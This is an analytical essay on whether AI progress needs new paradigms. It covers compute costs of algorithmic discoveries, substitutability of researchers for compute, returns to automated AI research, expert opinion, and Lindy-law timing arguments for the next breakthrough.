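In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated more directly how much compute it takes to find a new method. He listed 36 pretraining inventions used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper.

Of the two largest known gains in efficiency, one took little compute to find and the other needed large runs. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics chips. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on how to split a compute budget between model size and data took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much, apparently not counting Chinchilla itself. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, these two inventions account for most of the gain in efficiency since the LSTM.

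Nine of the 36 inventions needed almost no training compute. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so they can be checked without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which reduces the memory each chip needs, used machines with about 600 times the capacity of the transformer team's.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, examined whether legal caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have blocked only about half of the inventions he studied, but a much larger share of the recent ones. Seven of the eight that he dates to 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over 1,600 times the transformer paper's total. They may not have needed so much, because researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use less.

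Among inventions that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.4. The compute budgets of notable models grew faster, about 4.1-fold a year, so a published discovery now takes less compute relative to a large training run than it used to. If the trend for inventions continues, the median discovery will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than a frontier model used in 2025.

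These figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. The omissions could be very large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Much of that work had nothing to do with searching for new methods, but a single successful paper still seems a poor guide to how much compute a research programme needs.

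### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, is a popular example of clever methods making up for a shortage of chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse, so DeepSeek-V3 reduced the chip time needed for that performance at least 11-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes the reduction to mixture-of-experts, a more compact way of storing what attention needs, and lower-precision arithmetic.

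The 11-fold figure doesn't isolate the effect of better algorithms. The two companies used different training text, and lower precision makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's reported hours.

The compute figure for the final run also excludes the compute used to develop the methods. Barnett's list includes five inventions or validation studies by DeepSeek, and his estimates for them add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as Chinchilla's training run. DeepSeek did this with restricted access to chips, which is good evidence that a company well short of the largest budgets can find useful methods. However, Josephson points out that the most important methods it used work best at large scale. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

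### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory with few chips might hire more researchers to choose its experiments carefully. Whether that works depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that a company keeps its costs as low as possible for a given amount of research. If w is the wage and p the price of compute, its ratio of research compute K to staff L follows

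ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the company keeps compute per researcher the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits how much research even an unlimited number of researchers can do.

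Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the best current models, so it divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

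The models disagree because the price of compute fell while training runs grew. Companies bought much more compute per employee as it got cheaper, and in the first model this is evidence that compute can substitute for labor. But frontier runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In the second model, companies therefore spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they got more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

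The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The OpenAI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies a ratio closer to nine to one, although that estimate may use a broader definition of research. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, the second model could be badly wrong, because its number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption.

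The first model's estimate of σ also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from above 1 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of this check qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would change their conclusion.

The second model assumes that researchers can extrapolate from experiments smaller than a frontier run, but that they never get better at it. If they learned to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests, they could test more methods each year with the same compute. A theory that predicted scaling exponents could be valuable for this reason, even if it never led to a better architecture.

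### When research pays for more research

AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. More efficient software would then let the same chips do more research, which could make the software more efficient still. Whether this process speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done doubles.

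In the simplest case, AI does all the research and experiments need no extra compute. Let S be the total research done so far and A the efficiency of the software. Then

A ∝ Sʳ

and research accumulates at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, every doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress accelerates with no new chips. If r is 0.5, every doubling takes 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down. The threshold is r = 1.

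Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. They take each to be threefold a year, so r comes out at exactly 1. The same sum with other published rates of software progress shows how uncertain this is:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if research inputs triple each year |
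|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's guess) | 2.1 |

The first row is arguably the most relevant if training compute stops growing, because it leaves out gains that appeared only as training runs got larger. The last row probably includes a lot of gains from better data. Automated researchers might find such data harder to produce once they have used up what human experts can supply.

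*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a second requirement, that AI become able to do a growing share of research tasks as well as doing each of them with less compute. Many copies of a weak model may never do what a better model could, just as a thousand first-year students can't replace one outstanding researcher. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. A fixed stock of chips has to cover more work if AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient.

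He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1 for progress to be self-reinforcing, and they did in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty he can trace comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Progress was never self-reinforcing when he drew that rate from the slowest fifth of its range, but it was 85% of the time when he drew from the fastest fifth.

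The model covers only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could still stop the process even when both returns exceed 1.

### How much AI contributes to AI research so far

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the feedback is now. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

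The best available figure falls short of that. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude scored about 16 points lower, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point is rising.

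Other evidence from 2026 suggests that use is growing rapidly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

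AI systems have had less impressive results when they carry out research alone. The companies report that their models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of code, but solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out.

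### Faster code and new learning methods

Much of the success so far has come from making known calculations run faster, which is very different from inventing a new way for models to learn. A program can check in minutes whether new code gives the same answer in less time, but checking a new architecture requires training it, perhaps at several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where checking takes little time and computing power.

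The gains from faster code also have a lower ceiling, because a chip can't be more than fully busy. Parts of training that AI can't improve impose a similar limit. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. The total falls from 1 to 0.55, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts improving the remaining parts.

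AI might also get much better at AI research, mathematics and programming without improving as quickly at work whose results are hard to check. But a system with these narrower skills might find a learning algorithm that needs very little data while trying to raise benchmark scores, and AI would then quickly improve at a much broader range of work.

### Davidson's argument about data

Tom Davidson thinks automated researchers would deliberately find an algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does to learn a job. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he answers the objection that AI can't take over most jobs quickly because today's models would need millions of examples of each job. He argues that companies could automate AI research first and have the automated researchers develop the algorithm. If 1,000 people in each job then recorded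 their work for four months, the system would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

A learning algorithm developed on computer tasks might not work elsewhere, but Davidson replies that learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Davidson treats the human brain as proof that efficient learning is possible, though he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match the brain's efficiency. He also counts on better learning from the prompt, synthetic data and a search for new paradigms.

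He accepts that two problems would slow the research. The first, a "paradigm tax", is that AI systems learned about transformers from an enormous amount of human writing, which won't exist for a method that AI has just invented. The systems might match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them on methods the systems invent. The second is that people can no longer supply better examples once AI exceeds the best human experts, so AI has to construct them itself, which takes considerable compute.

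Davidson doesn't expect either problem to stop progress from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made the process take more than twice as long. He argues that they make each step harder by about the same proportion. In the formula for r, this lengthens every doubling by about the same proportion and leaves the factor 2^(1−r) unchanged. But if each new method were harder to teach than the last, r would fall, and he has no data that would rule this out.

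The more serious objection is that software progress may depend on growing compute, and Forethought concedes much of this. Some inventions help only as training runs grow, so software might improve half as fast if training compute stayed fixed. That would halve r, which Davidson says could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54. Since saving data usually takes extra compute, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would also have little compute to spare for a sample-efficient method.

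## Expert judgement and arguments about timing

Nobody can tell from data on research costs whether AI needs a new method or when one will arrive, so forecasters rely instead on the opinions of prominent researchers and on how long earlier methods lasted before they were replaced.

### What the sceptics want instead

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, so he played a large part in the turn to scale. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he said the field was turning back to research. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tinkered to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it carried little risk, since they knew that putting more compute and data into the same recipe would give them a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doesn't believe another 100-fold increase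 in scale would transform what models can do.

Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and Sutskever and Patel both expect that student to have the better career.

A value function might help by estimating how well a task is going before it ends. In simple reinforcement learning, a model can take thousands of steps and learn nothing until its final answer is graded, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks value functions would save compute, but that models could learn the same things more slowly without them. Better generalisation would need some other principle. He has ideas about what it is but declined to describe them,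 so outsiders can't judge them.

He gives a reason to think the principle exists. Evolution may have equipped people to see and move, but their ancestors never wrote programs, so people's skill at learning to program suggests that they are simply better at learning in general. He concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the principle harder to use.

After some listeners took him to mean that progress would stop, he clarified that scaling will keep improving models but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). That claim is hard to refute while he won't say what is missing. The 100-fold remark is easier to check, since compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year take just over three years to grow that much. However, companies will also change their methods in that time, so nobody is likely to see the effect of scale alone.

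While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that larger language models alone would not reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He wants systems that learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how the system's own actions would affect it. The system could then plan by comparing predicted outcomes. He has since left Meta to found a company to work on this. In September 2026 he still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy.

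Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argued in a 2025 interview that language models learn to imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from experience, by pursuing a goal and seeing what happens. He suspects that relying on human text will prove to be another way of building in human knowledge, and that systems that learn from experience will eventually overtake language models.

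Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with explicit manipulation of symbols, as in an ordinary computer program.

These four agree that something is missing but disagree about what. Companies have adopted parts of what the four ask for. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement from their own attempts, and many now write and run code. An enthusiast can count these as extensions of current methods even if a sceptic counts them as the new ideas that were needed.

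### Few people defend current methods as complete

Researchers at the leading companies are less committed to pure scaling than the debate suggests. A blog post, *AGI, ASI, A*I*, collects some of their remarks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, says it is "hard to know what we need". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says about half of its effort goes into scaling. Another researcher is "pretty sure" that the transformer isn't the last architecture.

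Amodei is more confident, saying that anyone who looks at how fast capabilities are increasing will think AGI could arrive by 2026 or 2027. But that trend already includes gains from new methods. The blog post notes that when GPT-4 came out, some people felt something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use followed. Extending the trend therefore assumes that similar inventions will keep coming, not that existing methods are enough.

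The argument also predates today's models. In 2019, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* gathered well-known criticisms of the methods of that time. It used a demanding standard for success, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No system meets that standard yet, so the critics haven't been proven wrong, but "current methods" now include some that didn't exist in 2019.

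### Money on both sides

Fortune notes that forecasts of early AGI help companies justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. Sceptics have interests too. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised about $3 billion on the promise of doing something different, and Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* puts its valuation at $32 billion in spring 2025. LeCun now has a company to fund, and university researchers can't compete on scale, so they have reason to hope that scale isn't enough.

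Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI has raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their compute over many products and lines of research, and that proving a new idea doesn't require the largest possible training run. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

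Both examples are real but favourable. By Barnett's count, the work behind Chinchilla took thousands of times as much compute as the transformer paper. Sutskever agreed with Patel that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. SSI probably has enough money to find a method like the transformer, whose advantage appears early, but it might not have enough to find one whose advantage appears only in very large runs.

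### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence of what researchers in general believe is a survey of members and contacts of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey was for a report on the future of the field, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). About 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

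Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose to answer about AGI, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applies it to all 475.

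Live Science also reports the question as being about large language models, but the actual wording covers every current approach. It concerns only whether scaling them would be enough, so a researcher who expects AGI within five years from a transformer with two new training techniques could honestly answer "very unlikely", as could one who thinks deep learning is a dead end. The result is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted pure scaling, but it doesn't show how large a change they thought necessary or how long they thought that change would take.

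Nearly 62% of those who answered a question on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and about 25% put the share at three-quarters or more. That is close to Marcus's position. However, the respondents answered before most of the recent progress in mathematics and on ARC-AGI, and some may have changed their minds.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley said in 2025 that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* repeats the remark. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose faster after April 2024 than before, which counts against a general plateau. Russell may still have been partly right about pretraining, since training models to reason accounts for some of the later gains.

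### Alexander's timing argument

Many people who think AGI needs a new paradigm conclude that it must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He grants that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long one usually takes to arrive.

Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Sceptics such as LeCun mostly think the field went wrong at the transformer, nine years ago. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has, and so expects another advance of that size in about nine years.

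The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life. If the paradigm has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total, T/L is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within t years if L is less than T + t, or in other words if T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T)

| Chance that a successor has arrived | Counting from the transformer (T = 9) | Counting from deep learning (T = 16) |
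|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander concludes that even a firm believer in new paradigms should assign a 25% chance to one arriving within three to five years, about when people who trust language models expect AGI. The same formula gives a 25% chance that nothing comparable to the transformer arrives for 27 years.

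The result depends heavily on which event starts the clock. Counting from chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024 makes T equal to 2, which gives a 25% chance of a successor within eight months. Someone who thinks the field needs a change as basic as the multi-layer perceptron would count from 1967 and get a 25% chance within about 20 years. The list also leaves out backpropagation and the LSTM. The formula gives no way to decide which past event the missing one will resemble.

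The formula is also hard to prove wrong because it relies on a single number, the age of the current paradigm. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given an even chance of another landmark by 1985. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. Under the formula, a wait at least that long had a 21% chance, so the 25-year miss is only weak evidence against it.

The exact shape of the curve matters less in the short run. If such advances arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28% instead of 25%. But the chance of two would be under 5%, and AGI might need two. Alexander's figure for AGI is based on the assumption that one will be enough.

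Alexander considers whether discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. He answers that fields attract more researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI is growing unusually fast as a field and will soon have AI systems to help. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

Counting research effort instead of years shows how much this could matter. Suppose effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and continues to do so. If the present effort is 1 unit a year, the total since 2017 is

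(1 − 1.2⁻⁹)/ln 1.2 ≈ 4.4

and the next three years add

(1.2³ − 1)/ln 1.2 ≈ 4.0

If we count effort instead of time, the chance of a successor within three years is 4.0/(4.0 + 4.4), or about 47%, nearly double the original 25%. If finding a successor gets harder at the same rate as effort grows, the chance falls back to 25%, and if it gets harder faster than that, the chance falls further. Calling the original figure an upper bound is therefore too strong.

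Getting the most from a new method also takes time. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. This is a fair point about chips, but it applies less well to a method that runs badly on those chips or needs years of tuning, as Hooker warns in describing a "hardware lottery".

### Would somebody have found it already?

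Alexander assumes that a better paradigm exists. An argument associated with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to doubt this. When a technology could make a lot of money, many people look for small improvements to it, and large gains usually come as a series of small ones. If a vastly better way to build AI were within reach, somebody would probably have found at least part of it.

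Byrnes, who bases his own expectations on the brain, accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies. But he points to inventions that people could have made much earlier, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has a differently shaped barrel, and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody has found a proof despite a $1 million prize, but that doesn't mean the proof must be long and complicated.

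The suitcase and the bat are weak comparisons, because few people were trying to improve either and companies weren't spending billions on the search. The chain reaction is a better comparison. Physicists couldn't have produced one much earlier because they lacked the nuclear physics, and Byrnes suggests that AI researchers may lack some equally important piece of understanding. That would explain how a large, well-funded field could miss a better method, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

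### How sudden the change would be

Byrnes expects the next paradigm in "probably 5 to 25 years" and thinks it would then develop extremely fast. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He expects training to need less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4 and around a thirtieth of that used for Chinchilla.

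Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks the change would be more gradual. He expects somebody to have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one, and thinks people will probably combine it with language models. He also expects the method to become useful on a huge cluster well before it can run on a gaming chip. He argues that the core of a modern language model is simple enough to explain in 30 pages, yet it still took years of work to reach today's systems.

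Byrnes replies that a partial version may do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody will notice it until it is almost finished. He also thinks that mixing in imitation of human text would hold the new method back. Another participant argues that change will be gradual because evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. One reply is that someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

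Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, to estimate the speed of the change. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human took roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. At 4.1-fold growth a year, compute budgets take about two and a half to four years to grow that much. If the new method first works on the largest clusters, the change should therefore take years. If it first works on a few chips, as Byrnes expects, a company with a large data centre could supply 300 times more compute almost immediately, which would be an overhang in the full sense.

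The transformer is closer to Greenblatt's picture, since it was introduced to improve translation and gained its largest advantages as budgets grew. Byrnes could fairly answer that it was a new architecture, not a new way of learning. His expectations have shifted somewhat, and by early 2026 he had stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He instead compared them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do everything a person can.

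### Whether companies are looking

Alexander adds that the leading companies won't risk much on a new paradigm while scaling language models still produces results. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals they already have, and then progress to continue from where it left off. He therefore thinks extrapolating from language models is the best forecast even if language models can't reach AGI.

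Sutskever describes the same lack of interest from the inside. He says scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas. If they are right, Christiano's argument is somewhat weaker, because the absence of a better method is weaker evidence when few people have looked for one. But the lack of interest also weakens the argument in Astral Codex Ten that the growing number of researchers will bring the next paradigm sooner, because those researchers help much less if nearly all of them are improving the current one.

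Companies sometimes invest in a new method before they have to. OpenAI developed reasoning training while larger pretraining runs were still producing better models. But that method built on an existing model and produced gains quickly, so it was much less risky than replacing the transformer.

A few months seems optimistic for a more radical change. The field took two years to correct Kaplan's scaling rule, even though the correction required no new invention. Alexander's forecast also depends on one of the existing proposals working. If none does, the companies will have to wait for a new idea, and by his formula that wait has a one-in-four chance of lasting more than 27 years.
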